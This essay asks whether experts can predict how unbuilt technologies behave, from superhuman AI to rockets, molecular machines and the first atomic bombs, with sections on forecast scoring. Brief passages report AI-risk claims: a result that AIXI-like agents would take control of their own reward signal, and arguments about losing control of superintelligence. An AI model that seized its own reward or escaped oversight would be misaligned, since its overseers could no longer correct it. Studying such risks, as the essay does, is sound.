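# Can anyone be an expert on a technology that has not been built?

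## What it means to know how an unbuilt machine will behave

Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, does not yet exist, and people disagree about whether anyone can know what it would do. Some say nobody can be an expert on something that doesn't exist. Others answer that engineers routinely predict how things will behave before they are built, and that without such predictions nobody would risk opening a new bridge.

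A comment under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the first position bluntly: "Because the AGI technology does not exist, we cannot research it." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full breadth of human abilities.) The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the case more carefully in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2017. He wrote that the properties of AGI are "completely unknown", and that claims about a future technology stop being falsifiable when it is far enough from anything people now understand. TechSpot reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, likened the demand for a safety plan to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a viewpoint article in a computing journal, supports the second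 position with the examples of spaceflight, computers and quantum computers, which scientists analysed before anyone could make them.

In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it, and members of the US Congress responded by calling for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If nobody can know anything about such machines, Wang's warning is a guess, and so is any reassurance. Brooks himself makes a claim about unbuilt machines when he predicts that dangerous ones will not arrive suddenly, because less capable and merely annoying ones will come first.

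### Four kinds of claim

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "how the machine will behave" as one question. A plan for the first bridge across an estuary, for example, raises several questions about how the bridge will behave.

A feasibility claim is about whether a kind of device can work at all. For a bridge, it might be about whether any known material could span the gap without a pier in the water. A performance claim is about how well the device will do its intended job, such as how many loaded lorries the deck will carry and how far it will sag under them. A behaviour claim is about what else the device will do, including things its designers never intended. The wind may set the deck swinging, road salt may corrode the cables, and the piers may slow the current until the harbour silts up. A social-effect claim is about when the bridge will open, what it will cost and whether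 the town on the far bank will grow.

These claims require different kinds of knowledge. An engineer can largely judge feasibility from material strengths and some arithmetic, and she can calculate the sag with a good structural model. Other behaviour is harder to predict, because the list of things that might happen is open-ended and she has to think of a question before she can calculate the answer. Someone who has never heard of a deck resonating in the wind will not check for it, however good her mathematics. The opening date and the cost depend on voters, contractors and interest rates, and a structural engineer knows no more about those than other people do.

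It can be possible to show that a technology is feasible without being able to support any other kind of claim about it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the known laws of physics would let someone write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. His argument did not include a date, a price or a list of uses. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead in 2007.

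Sorting the claims this way shows that some apparent opponents partly agree. LeCun dismisses fears of an AI takeover, yet in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in all domains. He therefore accepts that such machines are feasible, but objects to the claims about their behaviour. In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he explained that there is not yet "a good design for a superintelligent AI system". Yet in the same interview he makes behaviour claims himself, for instance that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that designers could hard-wire objectives which a system could not violate. Wang's post also mixes kinds of claim. "Arriving" is a social-effect claim, "vastly outperforming the best humans" is about performance, and loss of control is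 about behaviour.

Some of the best-known arguments that we cannot predict a new technology apply only to its social effects. The economist Tyler Cowen says that no one is good at predicting the longer-term outcomes of radical technological change, and asks how well people foresaw the final impact of the printing press or of fire. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes and attacks this passage in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly argues that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that an engineer of the time could not have worked out whether a particular boiler would burst.

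The same kind of calculation predicts a bridge's performance and its behaviour, but with a machine that chooses its own actions, it may be possible to predict how well it will perform without predicting what it will do. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) discusses "Vingean uncertainty", a term named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The idea is that as a program becomes more intelligent, an observer grows less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final outcome. An ordinary chess player facing a top program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its next move. This confidence depends on knowing the program's goal, which in chess is to win. When a system's goals are in doubt, knowing that it is very capable is little help in predicting what it will do.

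### Degrees of being unbuilt

A technology can be unbuilt in very different senses. At one extreme, it is only an idea. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* starts from a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that discussion of advanced AI is difficult because it concerns "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". Similarly, Brooks suggests that Isaac Newton, if handed an iPhone, could not guess that it needs recharging, because he lived before anyone had a scientific understanding of electricity.

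A worked design goes a step further by specifying a device closely enough to calculate from, even if no one could build it. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before John von Neumann, Konrad Zuse and others found out how to build them. Eric Drexler, who wrote about molecular machines, called this kind of work exploratory engineering. It uses known physical law, with large margins, to work out what devices are possible before anyone can make them.

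*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* extends the term "exploratory engineering" to cover AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every possible action in every possible computable universe and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run the original model, but researchers can prove things about computable variants of it. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of such agents would take direct control of their own reward signal, much as laboratory rats with a lever wired to the brain's reward circuitry kept pressing it and stopped eating. This is a claim about how an unbuilt machine would behave, and it follows from the design. It is weaker as a claim about real machines. The same article concedes that some experts see no path from AIXI to human-level AI. If they are right, the proof may describe agents that no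 one will ever build.

The next case is a device whose parts engineers have tested separately. For a bridge, they might have pulled samples of the cable until they snapped and put a model of the deck in a wind tunnel. But the assembled bridge is untested, and its parts affect one another in ways that separate tests do not reveal. Only a full-system test, a trial of the complete device under real operating conditions, reveals those effects. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI can never have such a test in time. Developers must align the system (make it pursue what they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill them, they write, and so without ever thoroughly testing their methods in "the real conditions that matter".

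Nobody doubts that engineers know how the fortieth motorway overpass of a standard design will behave, even before it is built. Whether people can know how an unbuilt device will behave depends on how far it lies outside the validation domain, the range of conditions in which people have checked a model's predictions against measurement. The fortieth overpass is well inside that domain, while a machine that exists only as an idea may have no model to check.

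### The forms of a prediction and how to score them

People also commit to their predictions to different degrees. Suppose several engineers predict how far the new bridge will sag under its heaviest load, and the builders later measure the sag.

A point estimate is a single number, such as 100 millimetres, and is simple to score. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) lists the usual measures, including the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the misses, and the mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging. Under the mean squared error, one miss of 50 millimetres counts as much as twenty-five misses of 10.

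A range needs a stated confidence, for example "between 60 and 180 millimetres, and I am 90% sure". Counting only whether the truth fell inside would reward absurdly wide ranges. The interval score deals with this by charging for width as well. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial risk, builds it from the penalties at the two ends of the range, and for a range from L to U these add up to

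(α/2) × (U − L) + the distance by which the truth fell outside,

where α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster admits to. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so the forecaster pays 5% of the width plus the size of any miss, and a lower score is better. The table applies this to the invented bridge, with two possible measurements.

| Forecast | If the sag is 100 mm | If the sag is 150 mm |
|---|---|---|
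| "100 mm" | exact | wrong by 50 mm |
| "95 to 105 mm", 90% sure | score 0.5 | score 45.5 |
| "60 to 180 mm", 90% sure | score 6 | score 6 |
| "0 to 1,000 mm", 90% sure | score 50 | score 50 |
| "no more than 300 mm" | holds | holds |

If the bridge sags by 150 millimetres, the point estimate is off by a third of the true value, while the range of 60 to 180 is right. The engineer who gave that range knew less than she would have liked and said so. Her colleague's narrower range would have scored better than hers if the sag had been 100, but it scores far worse at 150. The range from 0 to 1,000 is right in both cases but scores worst of all, because anyone could have offered it.

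A bound is a one-sided prediction, such as that the sag will not exceed 300 millimetres. It either holds or fails, and its usefulness depends on the decision at hand. If the builders have designed the joints to survive a sag of 400 millimetres, the bound is all they need, and it leaves them a margin of 100 millimetres. An engineer who cannot calculate the sag to within 50 millimetres may still be able to prove the bound, and so have very good knowledge that the bridge is safe without knowing exactly how far it will sag.

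Probabilities are the natural form for forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as whether the deck will crack in its first year, but they are the hardest forecasts to check. If the deck cracks, that does not refute a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance of cracking. The standard remedy is to grade forecasts with a scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the best-known one to Glenn Brier in 1950. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

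Brier wanted a scoring rule that would not reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs, and he found one. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when she announces what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

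The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper, but it scores forecasts of rare events differently. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second person's penalty is twice the first's. Someone who had said 0% would get an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of rule matters a great deal for predictions of catastrophe.

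These scores are informative only as averages over many cases. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% beats one who says 20% by an average of just 0.01 per case on the Brier score, while the difference between their scores typically varies by about 0.06 from one case to the next. It therefore takes roughly 150 cases to distinguish the better forecaster's skill from luck. Weather forecasters accumulate that many within months, but the first device of its kind provides only one, and if the event happens, the worse forecaster scores better. Bounds and ranges partly avoid this problem, because one measurement well outside a confident range is strong evidence against whoever stated it.

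### Two senses of expertise

In one minimal sense, an expert is someone with a proven record of correct judgement on the relevant kind of question, whatever the reason for that success. Alexander relies on this sense in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, his side of a 2026 dispute with the psychologist. In 2022, when the language model GPT-3 failed at sums as simple as one trophy plus two, Alexander argued that larger successors would get past such failures and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 got the sum right. This counts in Alexander's favour, though he picked the exchanges himself, and they concerned the next model in an existing series. Such a record is only weak evidence that someone can predict how a new kind of machine will behave.

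In the other sense, an expert understands a subject well enough to derive correct answers, including answers to questions that have never come up. Turing had this kind of expertise about computers when nobody could have had a track record with them. But outsiders have trouble telling such expertise from a confident story with a hidden mistake. A derivation is also reliable only if its premises are true, as the doubts about AIXI show.

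*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for basing his account of AI's prospects on surveys of experts, arguing that this gives the predictions "an air of scientific credibility". The paper accepts that surveying experts is respectable social science, but the results are only as reliable as the track record or understanding of the people who answered.

The two senses don't always go together, since someone may judge well without being able to explain how, or have a sound theory without ever having made a public forecast. The following cases, which cover bombs, aircraft, reactors and quantum computers, test both. In each, somebody made a prediction before the device existed and had some basis for it, and in most we can now compare the prediction with a measurement.

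## Arguments that such knowledge is impossible, and the reply from rocket design

In 1903 a Russian schoolteacher worked out what a rocket would need to reach orbit, 54 years before one did. His work is evidence against two arguments that nobody can be an expert on an unbuilt machine. The first, made by philosophers, is that nobody can foresee an invention. The second rests on psychologists' finding that expert judgement becomes reliable only with practice and correction.

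### Predicting what nobody has discovered

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, as Marx held that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps:

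1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, and therefore collapses.

Popper defended the second step, which is the crucial one, by arguing that if knowledge really grows, people will learn some things only tomorrow, and nobody can know those things today. He admitted that this was not a formal proof. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, he published the formal version only in 1982. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

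Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, applied the idea to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel because he has just invented it. MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying for the first time what a radically new thing is amounts to inventing it. It follows that nobody can predict a radically new concept before somebody has it.

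Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The objection is logically fair but makes little practical difference, since the essay accepts that people keep discovering things that nobody anticipated. More usefully, the essay points out that people can sometimes foresee an invention in outline, as some did at the start of the twentieth century when they predicted television without knowing how to make a set.

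MacIntyre's forecaster can no longer predict the invention of the wheel, but he is now well placed to predict how wheels will behave. He can work out that a cart will be easier to pull over hard ground than a sledge, and that the axle will wear away as it rubs against the hub. These predictions require a description detailed enough to reason from. "A machine that outthinks people" supports far fewer deductions than "a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle" because it describes an achievement without giving a mechanism.

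Popper's own account of science leaves room for such deductions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought scientific predictions are typically conditional, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Unconditional predictions, which he called prophecies, are possible over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system repeats its motions with nothing nearby to disturb it. Human societies are not systems of this kind. Popper also thought a trend could not substitute for a law, since a trend may reverse when the conditions behind it change.

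A conditional prediction, such as "a boiler with walls this thin will burst at this pressure", is true or false whether or not anyone builds the boiler. "Someone will build such a boiler by 1850" is a prophecy. Popper said his argument refutes only the prediction of historical developments, and only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how much farming would improve. McDonough adds that Marx may have helped to defeat his own forecast by publishing it, since capitalists could read it and change their ways. Publishing a prediction of a boiler's bursting pressure does not change the pressure at which it bursts.

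Popper's argument still limits what anyone can know about a device, even one with a full description, because the device's behaviour may depend on an effect that nobody has discovered. The argument also weakens claims that something is impossible more than claims that it is possible. Malthus in effect claimed that farmers could not feed a much larger population, and later discoveries proved him wrong. Later discoveries cannot undo a sound demonstration that a device would work, though they may lead to a better device. A claim of impossibility is safe from new inventions only if it follows from a law that every invention must obey, such as the conservation of energy.

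### Judgement without feedback

The psychological argument is about how people acquire good judgement. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled experts such as fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition failed. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed.

They define intuition, following the psychologist Herbert Simon, as recognition, in which a cue in the situation prompts a person to recall information from memory. Intuition can therefore be skilled only if the situation has reliable cues and the person has had a chance to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, and by one estimate a master learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came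 back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

Where either condition fails, experience makes people confident without making them accurate. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. In the Israeli army, Kahneman judged which candidates would make good officers. He still felt that he understood each candidate after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about expertise because they had studied different domains, such as clinical psychology and physics. Kahneman and Klein report that his list of occupations with real expertise included astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, and that stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts were among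 those who did poorly.

Nobody has watched a superhuman AI succeed or fail, so nobody can have a skilled gut feeling about one, whether dread or calm. Long experience with existing AI systems helps only as far as the new ones resemble them. Kahneman and Klein point out that even experts have gaps in their skill. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and firefighters with years of practice may not know how to handle a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding.

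Kahneman and Klein apply their two conditions to intuitive judgements, and treat deliberate calculation as a separate process that can check and replace intuition. Similarly, Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise, which people acquire from experience and training, from pure reasoning ability. A physicist can calculate the path of a spacecraft before its launch, even if she has no intuition about it. Her confidence still depends on feedback, but that feedback comes from centuries of testing the laws of motion rather than from the particular spacecraft.

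Calculation also relies on intuition, because somebody has to decide what to leave out. An engineer who ignores the wind when calculating the sag of a bridge uses what she learned from other bridges to judge that it doesn't matter. People are also bad at checking their answers. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of undergraduates at top American universities say the ball costs 10 cents, though a few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs 5. The psychological findings therefore don't refute derivation, but they are a good reason to ask who has checked a derivation and how much practice its author has had with similar devices.

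### Exploratory engineering and the rocket equation

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler agreed with the philosophers that nobody can predict the content of new scientific knowledge, since that would mean already having it. But he argued that engineers can discuss future devices without any such paradox, because they are working out what known laws allow. He developed this approach in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular machinery.

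A company designing a pump wants one that it can make with today's tools and sell at a profit. With exploratory engineering, Drexler wanted only to show that a certain class of device could work. He could therefore choose designs that are easy to analyse over designs that perform best, and allow very large margins wherever he was unsure of a quantity. If the design still works when every uncertain quantity takes its worst plausible value, then some device at least that good is possible. The result is a lower bound on what people could eventually build. Like Feynman's argument about the pinhead, it doesn't predict when they will build it or what it will cost.

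Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, published in 1903, is a clear example from long before the term existed. A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards. Each time it throws out 1% of its current mass, it gains about 1% of the speed at which the exhaust leaves it. Adding up these small gains as the rocket grows lighter gives

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the conservation of momentum, which physicists had been testing for more than two centuries, and it applies to any rocket, whatever its fuel. It leaves out gravity and air resistance, which engineers allow for by raising the speed that the rocket must gain. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and with those losses a rocket needs about 9.4.

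Rearranged, the equation gives the mass ratio (full mass divided by empty mass) as e raised to the power of 9.4 divided by the exhaust speed in kilometres per second. At an exhaust speed of 3.0, typical of kerosene and liquid oxygen, the ratio is about 23. About 96% of the rocket's launch mass must then be propellant, leaving 4% for the tanks, engines and cargo. At 4.4, which good engines burning hydrogen and oxygen can reach, the ratio falls to about 8.5, leaving nearly 12%. Tsiolkovsky proposed these two propellants in 1903, five years after James Dewar first liquefied hydrogen.

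The energy in the propellant also limits exhaust speed. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13.3 million joules per kilogram of the mixture. If all of that became motion, the exhaust would travel at √(2 × 13,300,000), or about 5,200 metres per second. No engine that gets its energy only from this reaction can exceed that speed, so a rocket that uses one cannot reach orbit with a mass ratio much below 6.

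These numbers show that chemical rockets can reach orbit, but only just, which is why they drop their empty tanks on the way up. The table shows how much this helps, assuming that tanks and engines make up a fixed share of each stage's own mass and that each stage of a two-stage rocket provides half the speed.

| Rocket | Cargo in orbit per 100 tonnes at launch, if structure is 10% of each stage | If 15% | If 20% |
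|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, exhaust at 3.0 km/s | none | none | none |
| Two stages, exhaust at 3.0 km/s | 1.5 t | 0.5 t | 0.01 t |
| One stage, exhaust at 4.4 km/s | 2.0 t | none | none |
| Two stages, exhaust at 4.4 km/s | 7.3 t | 5.2 t | 3.2 t |

Someone who did not know how heavy rocket tanks would be could not safely claim that a single-stage hydrogen rocket would work, because a small underestimate of the structure's weight would leave it unable to carry any cargo. It was much safer to claim that a two-stage hydrogen rocket would work, since it would do so even if the structure weighed twice as much. Exploratory engineers look for designs like the two-stage rocket, which work even if such estimates are wrong.

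The equation was far less useful for building an engine. Large rockets need pumps that can force tonnes of liquid into a chamber at high pressure, chamber walls that don't melt, and a way to steer. Tsiolkovsky had ideas about some of these problems, but engineers took decades to solve them. German engineers first combined turbine-driven pumps, fuel-cooled walls and gyroscopic guidance in a large rocket with the V-2, which flew successfully in 1942. Even after that, around 1960, engineers developing the F-1 engine for the American Moon rocket were surprised to find that pressure waves in the burning gas could destroy it within moments. They had no theory good enough to fix this, so they tried different baffles and injectors, and set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the vibration died away.

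Of the four kinds of claim, Tsiolkovsky had good grounds for a feasibility claim and part of a performance claim. He could not have used the rocket equation to predict how the F-1's flame would behave, and no one could have used it to work out what a launch would cost or when the first one would happen.

### The dispute over molecular machines

Drexler's own application of the method is much more controversial. He argued that factories full of molecular machines could build products by bringing reactive molecules together at exact positions. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that this could not work. He wrote that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control many atoms around the reaction site at once. Its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit, and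 the atoms they carried would stick to them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that assemble proteins in cells, already position molecules without them. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules together does not guarantee the desired reaction. Drexler said that his factories would work without water and use reactions chosen for those conditions. Neither man persuaded the other, and Smalley died in 2005.

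The dispute was about whether Drexler's premises had been tested under the conditions in which he used them. Tsiolkovsky relied on conservation of momentum, which everyone had good reason to believe, whereas Drexler assumed that long sequences of chemical steps would go right almost every time, using tools that nobody had made. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speeds of such systems, and it recommended experiments.

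Experiments have weakened the broadest form of Smalley's case but have not established Drexler's. In 2003 Japanese researchers reported removing a single silicon atom from a surface and putting another back, using only the mechanical contact of a microscope's tip. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a small artificial molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a set order, though very slowly. These experiments show that machines can control some reactions by position. Nobody has built anything like Drexler's factory. Twenty years of argument from first principles did not settle whether it is feasible, and the question remains open.

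### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks this sort of reasoning goes wrong even when each step looks reasonable. *If and Then* (2007), his critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, describes arguments that start with a mere possibility, such as "if people could one day enhance their brains with implants", and continue with a consequence that seems to need attention now. By the end of the sentence, writer and reader have started to treat the possibility as a fact. Nordmann thinks this habit wastes scarce ethical attention on problems that may never arise, while real ones are neglected.

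He is right about the slip. If a device has a one in ten chance of ever existing, then a consequence that is certain to follow from it also has only a one in ten chance of happening by that route, because a valid deduction does not make its premise more likely. Many of the claimed consequences are also social, such as implants widening the gap between rich and poor, and these do not follow from the device's physics the way a rocket's speed follows from its mass ratio.

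But a low probability isn't always a good reason to wait. Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied to this criticism in 2008 that it would be a mistake to limit ethics to scenarios that are not too speculative. The value of early thought depends partly on how much time people will have once a scenario becomes real. A lawyer in 1903 who read Tsiolkovsky and began to worry about who would own the Moon could safely have waited. States agreed in 1967 that none of them could claim it, ten years after the first satellite and two years before anyone landed there. If a technology allowed only weeks between the first working device and the harm, people would have to think about it while the device was still hypothetical.

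## The first atomic bombs before July 1945

Between March 1940 and July 1945, before anyone had set off an atomic bomb, physicists in Britain and the United States predicted whether one would work, how powerful it would be and what other effects it would have. They wrote down many of these predictions, so we can check them. They were right that a bomb was possible, but most of them badly underestimated the power of the first explosion. They judged one side effect correctly and another wrongly.

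An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction stops. The smallest amount that keeps it going is the critical mass. To calculate it, a physicist needs to know how many neutrons each fission releases, how neutrons scatter as they move through the material, and how likely a passing neutron is to split a nucleus. Physicists express this likelihood as the size of the target the nucleus presents, called the fission cross section.

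### The memorandum of March 1940

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees from Nazism working in Birmingham. The British government classed them as enemy aliens and kept them out of radar research, but it let them work on nuclear physics, which it thought less sensitive. Earlier estimates of the critical mass of ordinary uranium had run to tonnes. Frisch asked what would happen if a bomb contained only the rare lighter form, uranium-235. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the two men stared at each other, stunned, when the answer came out at about 600 grams.

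The modern figure is more than seventy times larger. In *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), Mark Chadwick attributes the error to a single input, a fission cross section about eight times too large. Frisch and Peierls seem to have taken it from a French experiment that measured how often fast neutrons interacted with natural uranium in any way, not just how often they split it.

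Yet their memorandum also gave a good estimate of the bomb's yield, the energy of the explosion expressed as the weight of TNT that would release as much. They estimated 10 kilotons, or 10,000 tons of TNT. Lestone and Rosen (2021) point out in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* that this is within about a factor of two of the yields of both bombs dropped on Japan. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb about 21.

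Both results can be true because yield also depends on how much material the bomb holds and how fast the reaction multiplies before the hot material flies apart and stops it. Overestimating the cross section makes the calculated critical mass too small but the calculated reaction too fast. Frisch and Peierls therefore imagined a bomb of a few kilograms that would split a large share of its material, while the real uranium bomb held far more and split a much smaller share. Splitting one kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 17 kilotons. The imagined bomb would have split about 0.6 kilograms and the Hiroshima bomb split about 0.9, so the yields were similar.

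The agreement was partly luck, but Frisch and Peierls had also correctly worked out what the yield depends on. Lestone and Rosen compared Frisch and Peierls's formula with two that physicists in the American project derived in 1943, apparently without knowing of the earlier one. They found that all three had the same form and differed only by a constant factor.

Many later copies of the memorandum contain a miscopied exponent that multiplies the estimated energy by a hundred, from 10 kilotons to 1,000. Anyone who judged the prediction from one of these copies would conclude that Frisch and Peierls had overestimated the energy of the real bombs by a factor of about 50 or more.

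James Chadwick, the physicist who had discovered the neutron, noticed that the cross section Frisch and Peierls had used was too large. In 1939 the American physicist Merle Tuve had published a measurement that implied a far smaller one. Chadwick suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, because it was well below the size of the nucleus. He also remembered that Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of fission, expected the cross section for fast neutrons to be no larger than that. The modern value lies between Tuve's figure and Bohr's limit. Frisch and Peierls had used a number about six times the limit, so they could have caught their mistake by checking it against that limit. Chadwick set up new measurements in Liverpool with Frisch rather than rely on the argument alone.

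Estimates of the critical mass kept changing for years. The table gives some of them as percentages of the modern value, using figures Mark Chadwick collected for uranium-235 with nothing around it to reflect neutrons back.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Percentage of the modern value |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 1% |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee, which the British government set up after the memorandum | 20% ("most likely"), 93% ("pessimistic") |
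| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 4% to 220% |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and J. Robert Oppenheimer | 11% |
| March 1943 | Richard Tolman | 33% to 98% |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer | 130% |
| Later in 1943 | Hans Bethe | 180% |

Only the National Academy's range contains the right answer, and its upper end is fifty times its lower end. Tolman's range is much narrower but doesn't quite include the right answer.

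The physicists' confidence that a bomb was possible hardly changed as these estimates rose and fell. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two American visitors that there was a 99% chance of producing an explosion if pure uranium-235 became available. The National Academy's committee called the conclusion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". At a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, new calculations showed that a bomb might need up to six times as much material as some earlier estimates. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), the other physicists there still regarded the bomb as a "settled issue" after two days and went on to discuss a much more powerful one.

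They could be so sure that a bomb was feasible because their estimate of the critical mass could be far off without changing that conclusion. An aircraft could carry a bomb with half a kilogram of uranium-235 or with a hundred times as much. The critical mass determined how large the separation factories had to be and how long they had to run, which affected the cost and timing. Chadwick's 99% was also conditional on having pure uranium-235, so it did not cover the risk that the factories would fail.

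### What nobody had measured in April 1943

The United States opened a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the spring of 1943 to design the bombs, with Oppenheimer as its director. The first reactor had started up in Chicago a few months earlier, but it ran on slow neutrons and a bomb would have to use fast ones. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, admits that no experiment had yet confirmed that a bomb's basic nuclear processes would work. Three gaps remained:

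- Physicists had counted the neutrons released when slow neutrons split uranium-235, but had not done the same for fast neutrons.
- They had not shown that the new neutrons came out quickly. If many of them came out late, the bomb would blow itself apart before much of its material had split.
- They had seen plutonium, the other possible bomb material, split into fragments, but had not checked how many neutrons it released.

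The official history calls it "extremely unlikely" that any of these would rule out an efficient explosion, and none did. In July 1943 the laboratory counted the neutrons from a barely visible speck of plutonium and found slightly more per fission than for uranium. Another experiment showed that the delays were negligible. The physicists were so sure of the remaining point that they did not check it until 1944. The government had decided to build huge reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to produce plutonium before the plutonium result came in.

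Designing a bomb also required much more accurate nuclear data. Atomic Archive's *Designing the Bomb* explains that the staff had to know the cross sections of uranium and plutonium for neutrons of many speeds, and how surrounding materials would absorb or reflect neutrons. They took apart four university particle accelerators, rebuilt them at Los Alamos and learned to measure extremely small samples. Mark Chadwick found that uncertainties in the data often exceeded 25 to 50% at the start of the project and had often fallen below 5 to 10% by 1945.

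Some early predictions were accurate partly by luck. In April 1943 Oppenheimer estimated the critical mass of plutonium inside a neutron reflector, and his figure matches the best modern calculation. But he had overestimated plutonium's cross section and underestimated the number of neutrons it releases, and the two errors cancelled. The laboratory's theorists also predicted almost exactly the critical mass of the Water Boiler, a small experimental reactor started up in May 1944. The success raised their standing, but they admitted at the time that such accuracy had to be partly luck, and later measurements did change the cross sections they had used.

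### The plutonium gun

The simplest way to set off a bomb was to use a gun to fire one piece of material into another, so that two pieces too small to explode became one that was large enough. But a stray neutron might start the reaction while the pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would then blow itself apart with little energy. The gun therefore had to be fast, and the material had to release very few neutrons of its own.

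At first the laboratory planned guns for both uranium and plutonium, and put most of its early effort into the plutonium one. The theorists knew that impurities of light elements would produce stray neutrons, and the chemists worked out how to remove nearly all of these impurities. Another source of stray neutrons was spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit. Emilio Segrè's group measured its rate in plutonium made with particle accelerators and found it low enough for the gun to work.

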